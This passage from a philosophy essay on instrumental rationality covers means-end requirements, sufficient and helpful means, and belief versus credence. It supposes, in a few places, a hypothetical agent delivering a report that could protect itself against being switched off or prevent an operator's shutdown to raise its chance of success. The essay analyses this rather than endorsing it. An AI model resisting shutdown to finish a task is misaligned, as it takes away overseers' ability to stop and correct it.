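Tenenbaum foresaw cases like this. In one of his examples, a man would like to earn a million dollars, but the only sure way he knows is to defraud his great-uncle. He won't do that, but he could become a lawyer or buy a lottery ticket. Tenenbaum says that such a person has to revise his end, and that one thing he can still do is *try* to earn a million dollars. On this view, trying to do something is a different action from doing it, and different means suffice for it. Patty is therefore rational after all, because lobbying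 is sufficient for trying to get a hire, even though it may not be sufficient for getting one.

Tenenbaum applies the same idea to a trip of his own. During the pandemic he set about travelling to Rio de Janeiro. After calling airlines and looking into the restrictions, he realised he didn't know whether he could get there and back on the dates he had. At that point, he says, travelling to Rio was no longer a possible action for him. He could try to travel there, look out for opportunities to go, or drop the idea. None of these would have been instrumentally irrational, since he thinks instrumental rationality forbids giving up an end only if it serves another end the agent still has.

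Paul reports that Tenenbaum glosses "trying" as "doing my best to succeed under the circumstances". The word must mean more here than making a minimal effort. Tenenbaum also thinks trying has standards of its own. Other things being equal, a rational agent that is trying to do something will choose the way that is more likely to succeed. So once an agent's end becomes trying to do something, differences in the probability of success matter to the agent in a way they didn't before.

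### Is Patty only trying?

Brunero objects that this distorts Patty's reasoning. If someone asked her what she was pursuing, she would say "a hire". It would be odd for her to say "I am pursuing trying to get a hire", and odder still to say "I am trying to try for a hire".

Tenenbaum replies that Patty needn't think in these words. When people reason, their own attitudes don't usually appear among their premises. Someone who wonders whether it will rain thinks about the clouds, not about her beliefs about them. Similarly, Patty reasons from "trying to get a hire", without the word "pursuing". He adds that people often aim only at trying. If a runner thinks of his end as winning the race, and someone points out that he can ensure this only by killing his competitors, he has to kill them or give up his end. It is more natural to say that he is running as fast as he can and hoping to win.

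In another objection, Brunero supposes that Patty succeeds. An observer would then naturally describe her lobbying and her written request as parts of getting a hire, just as whipping eggs is part of baking a cake. But Tenenbaum can't allow that getting a hire was an end she was pursuing, because she took no means that she knew to be sufficient for it. Tenenbaum answers that she may well have got the hire intentionally, but that this wasn't the end guiding her choice of means. He compares an agent's ends to a leader's orders. A reasonable leader who says "get a hire from your dean!" and then learns that this may not be possible will change the order to "try your best".

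The comparison is only partly convincing, because the leader who gives the second order still wants a hire and will judge Patty's efforts by whether they were likely to produce one. Tenenbaum himself had described a similar case differently in *Minimalism about Intention*. He imagined working on his car when he was unlikely to fix it. He was willing to grant that he might then only be trying to fix it, but he said that having the car fixed was still the end of his action and that it would be incoherent to pour acid into the engine at the same time. By the same reasoning, getting a hire is still Patty's end.

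Brunero also asks how Tenenbaum can explain why certain ends conflict. On Tenenbaum's theory, a rational agent who realises she can't achieve all of her ends gives up at least one of them. Suppose that Patty chairs her department, and that the chair automatically joins the hiring committee once the dean approves a hire. Patty then can't get a hire and stay off the committee, and it would be irrational for her to aim at both. But she can *try* to do both, since her attempt may fail. If her end is only to try, nothing seems to be wrong with her aims.

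Tenenbaum points out that it can be rational to try for two things that can't both be had, as when a video game player shoots at two targets knowing that the game won't let him hit both. He thinks Patty's case is different. If there is a hire, she will be on the committee, and nobody can try to do what they know to be impossible. So she can try to stay off the committee only by trying to prevent the hire, which is incompatible with trying to get one.

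This answers Brunero's example, but it doesn't fit one of Paul's. Someone trying to complete a marathon tomorrow could stay out all night with friends and still try to complete it. A rational runner won't do this, because it would keep her from *succeeding*. Tenenbaum can say that a runner who has been up all night isn't doing her best, but to say what doing her best involves, he has to look at what would get her to the finish. Paul concludes that people who are really trying hold themselves to standards that come from the end itself. If they don't achieve that end, they think they have failed, however hard they tried. So she sees no reason why someone unsure of writing a successful book can't have writing one as her end.

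Brunero's last objection concerns Phobic Patty, who also wants to hire a logician. The chair of mathematics has offered to give her one of his positions, and she only has to walk over to Mathematics Hall and collect the paperwork. But she has an intense phobia of the building and refuses to go, so she lobbies and writes requests just as Principled Patty does. Tenenbaum's theory seems to treat the two alike, since each is unwilling to take the one means she knows to be sufficient. Brunero thinks Phobic Patty is clearly irrational, whereas Principled Patty has a good reason for her refusal. In his view, a theory can't capture this difference without taking into account which reasons are good.

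Tenenbaum says the verdict depends on what the phobia is like. If Patty has lost control of what she does, she may be neither rational nor irrational. If the phobia makes her believe the building is dangerous, her belief is irrational, but her choice of means isn't. If going there would be so unpleasant that she has adopted the end of avoiding it, her choice makes sense given her ends, and Tenenbaum thinks no theory of rationality should rule this out. But she might judge that she ought to go and, through weakness of will, not go. Tenenbaum admits he still has misgivings about how his theory handles weakness of will, so his reply is incomplete for what may be the most natural version of the case.

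It seems better to accept that both Pattys are pursuing a hire and to weaken the principle, as the formula given earlier does. Each believes that she will get a hire only if she now intends one of several things, and each intends some of them, so neither plan is incomplete. This means that Phobic Patty's intentions are coherent, which Brunero may find hard to accept. But we can still criticise her for ignoring an excellent reason to walk across the campus and, if she judges that she ought to go, for failing to act on that judgment. Neither criticism applies to Principled Patty.

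### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Much of this dispute depends on how strictly "sufficient" is understood. A means might be sufficient because it *guarantees* the end whatever else happens, because it will achieve the end given what the agent *takes for granted*, or because it makes the end *likely enough*.

If sufficient means had to guarantee their ends, ordinary plans would never contain any. Suppose a cab has a 0.95 chance of getting Bratman to the airport on time. If he orders a second cab, and the two would fail independently, the chance that at least one gets him there is 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975. More cabs would raise the chance further but never to 1, and a closed road could stop them all. Even Tenenbaum's runner wouldn't guarantee his victory by killing his competitors, since he could still break a leg before the finish. An agent required to have a guarantee would have to give up practically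 all its ends.

A weaker requirement, that an agent come as close to a guarantee as it can, would make every safeguard compulsory. Bratman would have to order all the cabs he could, and the agent with the report would have to protect itself against power cuts, network faults and being switched off. An agent with limited time could never finish planning under this requirement.

Tenenbaum's theory avoids this result. His principle for sufficient means applies when the agent *knows* that the means will work, and he doesn't equate knowing this with a probability of 1, so the baker doesn't need a spare oven. If an agent's doubts are serious enough that it doesn't know this, its end becomes trying to achieve the original end, and it can take sufficient means to trying without guaranteeing success. So Tenenbaum needs to recast ends as tryings partly to keep his principle from demanding too much.

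The likely-enough reading is attractive for a different reason: it allows for the fact that, as Paul says, we often pursue a competitive career, a lasting relationship or good health without knowing of any means that will secure it. But this reading needs a threshold for "likely enough". If the threshold is 0.9, an applicant with thirty strong rivals has no sufficient means of getting the job, and would have to stop pursuing it. If the threshold is as high a chance as the agent can get, the requirement becomes "take the means that are most likely to bring about the end". Tenenbaum calls this version "obviously invalid", because an agent's other ends may make it perfectly rational to choose a less likely means. For example, Bratman can reasonably take a cheap bus that is slightly less reliable than an expensive cab.

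If any chance of success is enough, the requirement demands hardly anything. Tenenbaum imagines wanting a house and doing nothing about it except striking up a conversation with a rich person who might like him and offer to buy him one. He thinks any plausible version of the requirement would have to take the agent's other ends into account, and he doesn't see how to do that without ending up with something close to orthodox decision theory.

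Bratman's texts fit the taken-for-granted reading best. He mentions neither guarantees nor probabilities, and he says that a plan must contain what the agent *believes* is needed. An agent who takes it for granted that the roads will be open won't believe that he has to plan another route, so "cab at six" is a complete enough plan for getting to the airport. If he hears that the roads are closed, he has to plan again. He may prefer the more reliable of the cab and the bus, but coherence only requires him to settle on one.

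This reading needs qualifying, because Bratman doesn't require an agent to take everything that matters for granted. He intends to stop at the bookstore on his way home, although he doesn't take it for granted that he will remember. Principled Patty doesn't take it for granted that the committee will listen. Strictly, neither has a means that will achieve the end given what they take for granted. But neither believes that their plan now needs a further step, and Bratman's wording concerns only whether they believe this. For him, then, a plan must be sufficiently filled in, but the agent can still doubt whether it will succeed.

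The man who talks to a rich stranger and then just waits for a house hardly intends to get one, because he isn't treating it as a problem he has to solve. He could say that his plan has no gaps, since the stranger might buy him a house, but this doesn't show that the requirement is too easy to meet. An agent might also make a careless plan look complete by taking too much for granted. In that case its beliefs are at fault, and it should correct them by looking at the evidence.

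The agent with the report has a complete plan in Bratman's sense if it intends to finish writing the report and then send it, and takes for granted the power supply, the network and its own continued running. Doubting one of these would leave a gap in the plan only if the agent also came to believe that it now had to do something about the thing it doubted.

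## Means that only raise the chance of success

The agent with the report can have a complete plan and still be only 0.95 confident that the report will arrive. Its plan omits other acts that would raise that figure. To decide whether leaving them out is a fault, we need to know what it is for an act to raise the chance of an end, and whether having an end gives an agent reason to do everything that would help.

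### Higher than what?

Pr(e | a) is the probability that an end e comes about if the agent does act a. The act raises the probability of the end if Pr(e | a) is higher than a baseline probability. It is *merely* helpful if it does this but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the end.

The obvious baseline is the probability of the end if the agent leaves out the act. Rhys's sixth raffle ticket helps because his chance is better with six tickets than with five. But someone who leaves out one act will do something else instead, and the baseline depends on what that is. Bedke gives an example in which he wants to finish a paper and can spend the day in one of four places. He is going to the coffee shop, but if he didn't go there, he would go to the movies. Ruling out either of the other two places, one of which is home, would not change where he goes, so if he didn't stay home, he would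 still go to the coffee shop.

| Act | Chance of finishing | Gain over what he would do if he left the act out | Gain over the worst he could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Coffee shop | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 |
| Park | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Movies | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |

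On the omission baseline, going to the coffee shop is an excellent means and staying home isn't a means at all, although he is equally likely to finish in either place. This happens because the baseline changes from act to act. Bedke therefore compares every act with the worst one available, which here is going to the movies. Staying home and going to the coffee shop then count as equally good means, and going to the park counts as a poorer means instead of a hindrance.

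Other baselines have similar problems. One option is to compare an act with the average of its alternatives. If the alternatives to the park are the movies (0.25) and home (0.75), the average is 0.5, and the park isn't a means. If working at home becomes slightly less reliable, at 0.74, the park becomes a means, though nothing about the park has changed. Another option is to use the probability of the end before the agent acts. But if he is very likely to stay home, that probability is already high, and the park again isn't a means. With a baseline of zero, even the most damaging act on the list counts as a means if it leaves the end some chance. Bedke still considers zero a close second to his own baseline, because his own makes an act's status depend on which other acts are on the list.

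On Bedke's theory, the weight of the reason to do a is

g × (Pr(e | a) − Pr(e | w)),

where g is the weight of the reason for the end and w is the act that makes the end least likely. Since w is the same for every act, it drops out when we compare two of them: the reason for a exceeds the reason for b by g × (Pr(e | a) − Pr(e | b)). Suppose the worst thing the agent with the report could do is delete its draft. Simply carrying on then already counts as a means with a gain of 0.95, and preventing the shutdown as well would add at most 0.05. So a fixed baseline affects which acts we call means, but not how much better one is than another. When we ask what an agent gives up by leaving an act out, the omission baseline is the more useful one, and it is safe to use if leaving the act out changes nothing else, as with the second interceptor.

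A higher probability isn't enough, whichever baseline is used. Kolodny describes a boxer who grits his teeth whenever he is about to punch. He is more likely to land a punch when he has gritted his teeth, but gritting them doesn't help him land it. Bedke therefore adds that the end must be more probable partly because of the act. In *Probabilizing the end*, Stegenga (2012) proposes instead that we calculate the probabilities among boxers in general, for whom gritting their teeth mostly warns the opponent.

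### From a reason for the end to a reason for the means

Philosophers say that a reason *transmits* when a reason to achieve an end gives someone a reason to take a means to it. Raz, Kolodny, Stegenga and Bedke all think that reasons transmit to some means that aren't necessary, but their principles differ.

On Raz's facilitative principle, if we have an undefeated reason to do something, we have reason to carry out "any one (but only one)" of the alternative plans that would facilitate it. The principle doesn't refer to probabilities. Brunero (2024), in *The Primacy of the Practical*, quotes it alongside a principle of Kolodny's. On Kolodny's principle, if there is a reason to achieve an end, and some chance that an act would help to bring it about in a way that isn't superfluous, there is a reason for the act. The strength of that reason depends on the chance that the act would help and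 on the reasons for the end.

An act's chance of *helping* may differ from the amount by which it raises the probability of the end. In the missile case, firing a second interceptor raises the chance of stopping the warhead from 0.5 to 0.75. Bedke adds an electromagnetic pulse with a 0.4 chance of disabling the warhead before the first interceptor reaches it. The pulse would raise the total to 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The second interceptor helps only if the first misses and the second hits, a probability of 0.25, while the pulse helps whenever it works, a probability of 0.4. If the strength of your reason to do something depends on its chance of helping, you have more reason to send the pulse, even though firing the second interceptor makes it more likely that everyone is saved.

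Bedke thinks this counts against Kolodny, but Kolodny's clause about superfluous help may provide an answer. If the pulse disables a warhead that the first interceptor was going to hit anyway, its help is superfluous. The pulse makes a difference only when it works and the first interceptor would have missed, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. It raises the chance of success by the same amount, so on this reading the two theories agree. Bedke allows that a broad enough reading of "helping" might have this result.

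Stegenga measures transmission by a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(a | e) ÷ Pr(a | not e).

This ratio compares how common the act is when the end comes about with how common it is when the end doesn't. A reason for the end transmits to the act if the ratio is above 1, and it transmits more strongly the higher the ratio. Suppose 80 per cent of people who lose weight have been exercising, as have 60 per cent of those who don't. The ratio is about 1.3, so a reason to lose weight transmits moderately to exercising.

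### Two drugs and a book review

Suppose a patient has just swallowed a drug that is certain to cure her infection, and a second drug would have been equally certain to cure it. She seems to have no reason to take the second drug now. The gain from taking it is zero on the omission baseline, and its help would be superfluous on Kolodny's principle. Stegenga describes a similar case, in which Brainy Beth does well in every exam without studying, so her ratio for studying is about 1. Raz's "only one" also fits, since the patient had reason to take either drug but doesn't need both.

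Bedke's theory needs more care here. If the patient could also take an antidote that cancels the first drug, taking the second drug is much better than the worst thing she could do. But reading the newspaper is also better than the worst option, and by the same amount, so she has no more reason to take the second drug than to read.

Now suppose each drug works with a probability of 0.9, and the two fail independently. The second drug is no longer superfluous, because it raises her chance of recovery from 0.9 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. On Bedke's and Kolodny's principles, she has more reason to take it than to leave it, in proportion to the gain of 0.09. Raz's principle fits less well, because taking the first drug no longer guarantees that she will recover. He would have to count taking both drugs as one of her plans. But if the second drug would make her feel sick for a week, she could reasonably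 decline it, and we wouldn't conclude that she didn't intend to recover.

Professor Procrastinate can't review the book unless he accepts the commission, but if he accepts, he has only one chance in ten of writing the review. On Bedke's and Kolodny's principles, he has about a tenth as much reason to accept as he has to write the review. If a more reliable reviewer would otherwise take the job, the reasons against accepting could easily outweigh his reason to accept.

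This seems right if we are deciding whether to offer Procrastinate the commission, but less right as advice to him, because he could accept and then write the review. In a similar example from Bedke, Bedke has a 0.5 chance of finishing his paper if he stays home, where he may well play video games, and a 0.75 chance if he goes to the park, where he will hurt himself and then probably finish the paper in hospital. He therefore has more reason to go to the park than to stay home. But if the options include "stay home and work", which makes finishing certain, he has most reason to do that. Similarly, "accept and write" is Procrastinate's best option if it is on the list. Bedke leaves open whether one list is the right one for an agent to use.

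Stegenga's ratio is less helpful here. Procrastinate never writes a review without accepting, so the top of the ratio is 1. If he accepts half the commissions he receives, the ratio for accepting is about 2. If he accepts only one in a hundred, it is about 111, and Stegenga takes a ratio in three digits to indicate "practical necessity". Yet accepting gives him the same one in ten chance of writing the review in both cases. Contrary to what Stegenga argues, the ratio depends on how likely the agent is to do the act. Stegenga's reason is that this probability cancels out when we apply Bayes' theorem, but the probability of the end stays in the formula, and that depends on how often Procrastinate accepts.

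The necessary-means requirement applies to accepting the commission but not to taking the second drug, even if the patient has much more reason to take the drug than Procrastinate has to accept.

### Too many reasons

If a reason transmits to every act that would help, people seem to have strange reasons. Broome imagines that you have an undefeated reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon, and that you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. He thinks you have no reason to kill yourself. If "any one" in Raz's principle means "each one", the principle wrongly implies that you do, though Broome doesn't think Raz intends that reading.

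Stegenga claims that the likelihood ratio avoids the problem. He grants that killing yourself makes you more likely to avoid hunger, but he argues that its likelihood ratio is below 1 because people who kill themselves almost always do so for other ends. These two claims can't both be true of the same probabilities, because the ratio is above 1 exactly when the act makes the end more likely. People who kill themselves for other ends also avoid hunger, so we have to count them among those who achieved that end.

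In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken examine a liberal principle on which a final reason to do something transmits to every means of doing it. A final reason is one that isn't itself a reason to take a means to something else. Without the restriction to final reasons, a reason to make a friend happy could become a reason to buy him a present, then to steal the money for it from him, and then to kill him to steal it. The restriction blocks this chain because killing him isn't a means to making him happy.

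But the principle still has implausible results. Suppose a president has a mild headache and could cure it either by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of other people. On the liberal principle, the headache gives him a reason to launch the missile. A defender could say that his final reason is only to avoid pain in ways that don't burden people unnecessarily. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that we would have to build a clause like this into every final reason, which seems artificial.

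Mark Schroeder defends such results differently. He thinks that saying there is a reason to do something usually suggests that the reason is fairly weighty, so it sounds wrong to mention a very weak one even if it exists. Kiesewetter and Gertken point out that the reason to save one valuable painting is far weaker than the reason to save a thousand others, yet it sounds fine to mention it. Schroeder might answer that one painting still matters a good deal, whereas a mild headache doesn't. But they add that we can explicitly cancel the suggestion of weight by saying that we include reasons too weak to affect the decision. Even then, it seems wrong to say that the headache gives the president a reason to launch.

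One argument for the liberal principle supposes that you can reach a drowning person by boat, or more slowly by an exhausting swim. You surely have more reason to swim than to do nothing, which may seem to show that you have some reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken answer that "more reason" often means only that one option is preferable overall. There is more reason to touch your nose than to kill an innocent person, but it doesn't follow that there is any reason to touch your nose. Another argument is that someone who swims out to save the person is acting for a reason, so there must be a reason to swim. Kiesewetter and Gertken reply that she may be doing one of the things that count as saving the person. A donkey between two equally good piles of hay has decisive reason to eat from one of them, though not from the left one in particular, and it can still eat from the left one for a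 reason.

They propose that a final reason to do something gives us a reason to *take means* to doing it, but not a reason for each means. They also accept that we have reason to take whatever is a necessary part of an optimal sufficient means, where "optimal" covers effectiveness, efficiency and our other final reasons. This explains why you should take the boat, and why a president with no pills needn't have even a weak reason to launch missiles.

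It is hard to settle whether the president has no reason or a negligible one, but neither answer supports a requirement to take every helpful means. On the liberal principle, there is a reason to take each helpful means, but other reasons can outweigh it. On Kiesewetter and Gertken's view, there is no reason at all to take some helpful means. On their view, the reason to take means to an end also resembles the sufficient-means requirement, since an agent can comply with either in any of several ways.

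### Broome's premise about the best means

All these principles start from a reason to pursue the end. But people can intend ends that they have no reason to pursue, and Broome denies that intending an end creates a reason to pursue it. People can still work out how to achieve such ends, and Broome (2002), in *Practical reasoning*, explains how they can do this when no single means is necessary.

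On his account, practical reasoning ends in an intention, and it is correct when the contents of the agent's attitudes form a valid inference. This works for necessary means. The Queen could reason, "I shall catch the ten o'clock plane; I shall catch it only if I get up at five; so I shall get up at five." The first and last steps express intentions, and the middle one expresses a belief. But the account doesn't work for Bratman's example of taking a cab. "I shall fly tonight; a cab would get me to the airport; so I shall take a cab" is invalid, because he might take the bus instead.

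Broome rejects adding a premise that Bratman ought to take the cab, or using decision theory to compare the options, because both bring in views about what is good that are independent of the end. A person can reason correctly about the means to an end that isn't worth pursuing. Broome instead uses the premise that the cab is the *best means* to the end. Bratman would then reason, "I shall fly tonight; the best means of getting to the airport is a cab; so I shall take a cab." This reasoning still isn't deductively valid, since Bratman could fly without taking the best means of getting to the airport. Broome therefore needs a separate principle that allows us to reason from an end to the best means.

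In his later comment on Raz, Broome makes the stronger claim that rationality requires us to intend whatever we believe is the best means to an end we intend. If that is right, an agent may have to take a step that isn't necessary for its end.

How much this requires depends on what makes a means the best. If the best means is the one most likely to succeed, Bratman has to take the more reliable cab however much it costs. If "best" also takes into account his money, his time and his other ends, he can take the bus. But judging the best means this way is close to the general judgment about what is good that Broome wanted to keep out of the reasoning. The premise also doesn't help the agent choose between two equally good means, such as the two cans of beans, although the agent must still choose one. On either reading, the requirement covers a helpful step only if the agent believes that the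 step is part of the best means.

### Why helping isn't enough for a requirement

Suppose agents were required to intend every means they believe would raise the chance of achieving their end. On Bedke's baseline, nobody could comply. The acts in his example exclude one another, and every act except the worst can be a means, so the agent would have to spend the day at home, in the coffee shop and in the park. We could restrict the requirement to acts that an agent can do together, and compare each act with not doing it. But the agent would then have to take every available safeguard, including a second drug that causes a week of sickness, since the amount by which an act raises the chance of success doesn't reflect the act's drawbacks.

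We could allow for the drawbacks of a helpful means by requiring an agent to take it only if it is worth taking. The agent would then have to weigh the means against its other ends, so the requirement would depend on a conclusion about what is worthwhile, not just on the fact that the act helps.

An agent can also decline a helpful means without being incoherent. As with the second interceptor, the patient can correctly believe that the second drug would improve her chance of recovery, decline it, and still recover as she intends.

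Tenenbaum's theory has a principle for reasoning about helpful means, which Brunero quotes:

1. The agent is pursuing A.
2. Pursuing B₁, B₂, … and Bₙ together is a contributory means to pursuing A.
3. So the agent pursues Bᵢ, for any i between 1 and n.

A contributory means is one that helps achieve the end. The principle for contributory means, unlike the one for sufficient means, doesn't add that the agent must also pursue the other parts of a sufficient means. Someone who wants to win a raffle and sees that another ticket would help can reason her way to buying one.

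Tenenbaum holds that an agent is irrational if she knowingly pursues no sufficient means to her end, but he doesn't state a similar requirement for contributory means. Brunero asks why the principle about sufficient means generates a requirement when the one about contributory means doesn't, and says it isn't clear to him how Tenenbaum would answer. Part of the answer may be Broome's point, which Brunero mentions, that reasoning can be good without being compulsory. If you believe p and believe that q follows from it, you can correctly infer q, but you needn't if you don't care whether q is true.

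That explains how reasoning to a contributory means could be optional, but not why reasoning to a sufficient means is required. The difference seems to be that an agent with no sufficient means knows that its plan, as it stands, won't achieve its end, while an agent that declines a contributory means may already have everything it needs. The raffle player with five tickets, for example, can win without a sixth. If declining one helpful step after another left her with no way to win, she would violate the requirement on sufficient means, so we don't need a further requirement for each step.

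### Refusing a step that costs nothing

Some helpful steps have no drawback and no competing alternative. Suppose a man intends to get a letter to his sister. He has written her street and town on the envelope and thinks the letter has a 0.95 chance of arriving. Adding the postcode would raise this to 0.99. He knows the postcode, has a pen, doesn't mind writing it, and believes its only effect would be to help the letter arrive. He thinks about adding it and decides not to.

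Something seems to be wrong with him, even though his plan has no gap and the postcode isn't a necessary means, since the letter will probably arrive without it. If an agent can be at fault for refusing a step like this, perhaps intentions do require helpful means whenever nothing counts against them.

He may not really intend the letter to arrive. An agent that intends an end is normally disposed to look for ways of achieving it, so his refusal is some evidence that he lacks the intention. The evidence would be strong if he also refused to check the street number or use a working postbox. But suppose he walks through the rain to post the letter and would write another if this one got lost. Then it is hard to deny that he intends it to arrive, and his refusal shows at most that he isn't disposed to do everything he can to help it arrive.

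He may instead be incoherent. If he believes that adding the postcode is part of the best means of getting the letter to his sister, he violates Broome's best-means requirement by leaving it out. If he judges that he ought to add it, he is acting against his own judgment. But the original description includes neither attitude. He only intends an end, believes that a step would help, and sees nothing against it. He could conclude from this that the step belongs to the best means, and if he doesn't, he is reasoning badly, which is a different fault from having incoherent attitudes.

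On Tenenbaum's theory, whether the man is irrational depends on what he knows. If he knows that the letter will arrive as it is, he already has a sufficient means and has only declined a contributory one, so perhaps he is not irrational. If he is too doubtful to know this, he can only be *trying* to get it there, and he is irrational not to choose the way that is more likely to succeed, since nothing counts against it. This result is uncomfortable because he refuses the same improvement in both cases, and it has no drawbacks in either.

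The most natural explanation is that he fails to respond to a reason. If he has a reason to get the letter to his sister, then on Bedke's formula he has more reason to add the postcode than to leave it off, by 0.04 of the weight of that reason. The difference is small, but he has no reason against adding it. Kiesewetter and Gertken can agree without accepting the liberal principle, since adding the postcode is a necessary part of the optimal means. The explanation also fits Brunero's standard for judging Phobic Patty. He thinks she is irrational because she has no good reason to avoid the one means she knows would work, and the man likewise has no good reason to leave off the postcode.

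This explanation has trouble with worthless ends. Suppose the letter is an anonymous threat that the man has no reason to send. He has no reason to add the postcode either, but his refusal seems just as strange. We can say that he treats the threat as worth sending but ignores something that would count in favour of adding the postcode if he were right. If he doesn't think it is worth sending, the bigger question is why he intends to send it. Either way, we can explain what is strange about him without supposing that an intention requires every improvement that has no drawbacks.

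The criticism also holds only if nothing counts against the step. If the man would rather not reveal exactly where his sister lives to anyone who sees the envelope, he has a reason to weigh against the extra 0.04, and he can coherently post the letter as it is. The agent with the report is in a similar position if it counts the operator's ability to switch it off as a reason against preventing the shutdown.

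## When a means is believed necessary but not certainly so

Brunero's formula for the necessary-means requirement applies once an agent believes that it will achieve its end only if it intends a certain means. The formula doesn't mention probabilities, but an agent can hold this belief and still think there is a small chance of succeeding without the means. An agent that takes that chance violates the requirement. Núñez (2019), in *Requirements of intention in light of belief*, argues that such an agent can still be perfectly rational.

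The first premise of his argument is the familiar idea that belief doesn't imply certainty. If it did, people would believe very little. They also couldn't rationally change their minds, because on the usual Bayesian rule for updating, no evidence can lower a credence of 1. The second premise is that nobody should be willing to bet on something however bad the odds unless they are certain of it. Suppose you are 0.9 confident that a train will be on time. A bet that pays you $1 if it is and costs you $9 if it isn't breaks even on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If you stood to lose $20 instead of $9, you should refuse the bet, though you might still believe that the train will be on time.

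Núñez thinks relying on a belief when making a decision is a way of betting on it. He believes his blood type is O-positive because he remembers several doctors telling him so, but he isn't certain. Someone asks him for his blood type and offers a $10 test that would settle the matter. If the person is a student collecting statistics, he should just answer. If the person is a paramedic about to give him a transfusion, he should pay for the test. His belief and his evidence are the same in both cases. On the assumption that he is O-positive, the test is a waste of money in both, but with the paramedic too much depends on that assumption for him to make it.

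### Coco and Mocha

A zoo vet intends that Coco, a newborn gorilla, survive. Coco has a defective organ, and the only possible donor is his sibling, Mocha, who would survive the operation but be severely harmed. The vet believes that Coco will die unless she intends to transplant the organ. She also knows of an experimental treatment that has had little success so far, and thinks there is a very slight chance it would work. Núñez sets ethical concerns aside and gives her full authority to decide. He thinks she can rationally choose the treatment.

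If she does, she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she intends the transplant, and doesn't intend the transplant. The requirement forbids this combination. Núñez assumes that anyone who breaches a genuine requirement of rationality is to some extent irrational. If the vet isn't irrational at all, the requirement as it stands isn't genuine.

Suppose the vet gives the treatment a 0.03 chance of working and is sure that the transplant would work. Once she takes the 0.03 seriously, she is comparing two ways of making Coco's survival more likely, rather than refusing the only possible way to achieve her end. The transplant is far more likely to save Coco, but it harms Mocha, and she can weigh that harm against the better chance of success. Although she believes the transplant is necessary, for this decision it is a means that only raises the chance of success.

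The case doesn't show that she could refuse the transplant and do nothing. If she were certain that Coco would die unless he had one of the two procedures, she couldn't coherently reject both and still intend that he survive. Núñez objects to applying the requirement to beliefs that fall short of certainty, and he allows that a version stated in terms of certainty may be correct.

He makes the same objection to related requirements. In one case, he believes his dog has rabies, and he intends to kill the dog if it does. He doesn't yet intend to kill it, because he is waiting for the results of a blood test. In another, a doctor believes a large dose of a drug will kill her patient, but there is a very slight chance that it will save the patient, and nothing else could. The doctor intends to save the patient and intends to give the dose, although she believes she can't do both. Both people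 seem to be acting sensibly.

### Which possibilities are open

Núñez still thinks that coherence matters. On his view, an agent's intentions have to fit the possibilities that it treats as open when it deliberates. Its beliefs often determine which possibilities these are, but not when relying on a belief would be too risky.

He states his repair for the requirement not to intend two ends that one believes to be inconsistent. On the revised version, an agent shouldn't intend both ends while *deliberating under the assumption* that they are inconsistent. The same change to the necessary-means requirement gives the following:

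An agent is irrational if it intends e, deliberates under the assumption that it will achieve e only if it intends m, and does not intend m.

The vet complies with the revised requirement, because she doesn't deliberate under the assumption that only the transplant can save Coco. The requirement could also apply to an agent who lacks the belief that the means is necessary. A builder might believe that the ground is firm but plan as if it were soft, to be safe. Suppose her house would stand on soft ground only with deep foundations. She seems incoherent if she keeps planning as if the ground were soft and intends to build a house that stands, but doesn't intend to dig deep foundations. Núñez finds this kind of result plausible but doesn't argue for it.

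The repair also affects which means count as necessary or sufficient, because both depend on which possibilities the agent treats as open. A means is necessary if the agent takes it in every open possibility where the end comes about, and sufficient if the end comes about in every open possibility where the agent takes it. Treating more possibilities as open can therefore make a necessary means unnecessary or a sufficient means insufficient, but never the reverse. The vet treats the treatment's success as open, so the transplant becomes unnecessary.

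This may make the requirement too easy to escape. The traveller who refuses to buy a ticket to New York could say he treats it as open that a stranger will hand him one, and he would then comply with the revised requirement, although he seems no better off than before. We can still criticise him for leaving his trip to such a remote chance when, unlike the vet, he has no good reason to avoid the obvious means. But to make this criticism we need to know when an agent should rely on its beliefs and when on its credences. Núñez says he has no theory of this, and suspects that the answer depends on which way of deliberating maximises expected utility. If he is right, probabilities and values help to determine when the requirement applies, even though neither appears in its wording.

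Restricting the requirement to agents who are certain that the means is necessary would avoid this dependence, but the requirement would then apply to hardly anyone. The traveller, for example, isn't strictly certain that nobody will give him a ticket.

### Does the vet believe that the transplant is necessary?

A defender of the original requirement could deny that the vet believes only a transplant will save Coco. On some views, to believe something is to be confident enough of it to rely on it in the decision at hand. The vet isn't willing to rely on this claim because so much is at stake for Mocha, so on these views she doesn't believe it and doesn't breach the requirement.

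Núñez thinks this view has incredible consequences. You presumably believe that you have a head and that you have hands, and are equally confident of both. Suppose someone offers you a bet that you have a head, at odds so bad that you would refuse it. On this view, you would stop believing that you have a head but go on believing that you have hands, though your evidence and your confidence hadn't changed.

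On a more moderate view, the stakes affect only how much evidence a person needs to justify a belief. The vet would then believe the transplant is necessary, but perhaps without enough evidence for so serious a decision. Núñez replies that the fault would lie in the vet's belief alone, not in how it combines with her intentions.

He admits that someone convinced of the original requirement could reverse his argument and treat the vet's case as evidence that belief varies with the stakes. Alonso (2020), in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*, suggests how other views of belief bear on this. People who think that rational belief is just credence above a fixed threshold will naturally deny, as Núñez does, that breaching the requirement is always irrational. Many who think that belief isn't reducible to credence hold that practical matters such as the stakes help determine what it is rational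 to believe, and on their view the requirement would rest partly on practical grounds. This dispute matters less here, because the vet can rationally choose the treatment whether she lacks the belief or has it and needn't rely on it.

### Is Coco's survival only an aim?

Another reply is that the vet doesn't intend that Coco survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, in which a person believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car. He won't steal it, but he thinks there is a very small chance of getting there on time by bike. The entry suggests that he can rationally have the *goal* or *aim* of arriving on time, but perhaps not the intention.

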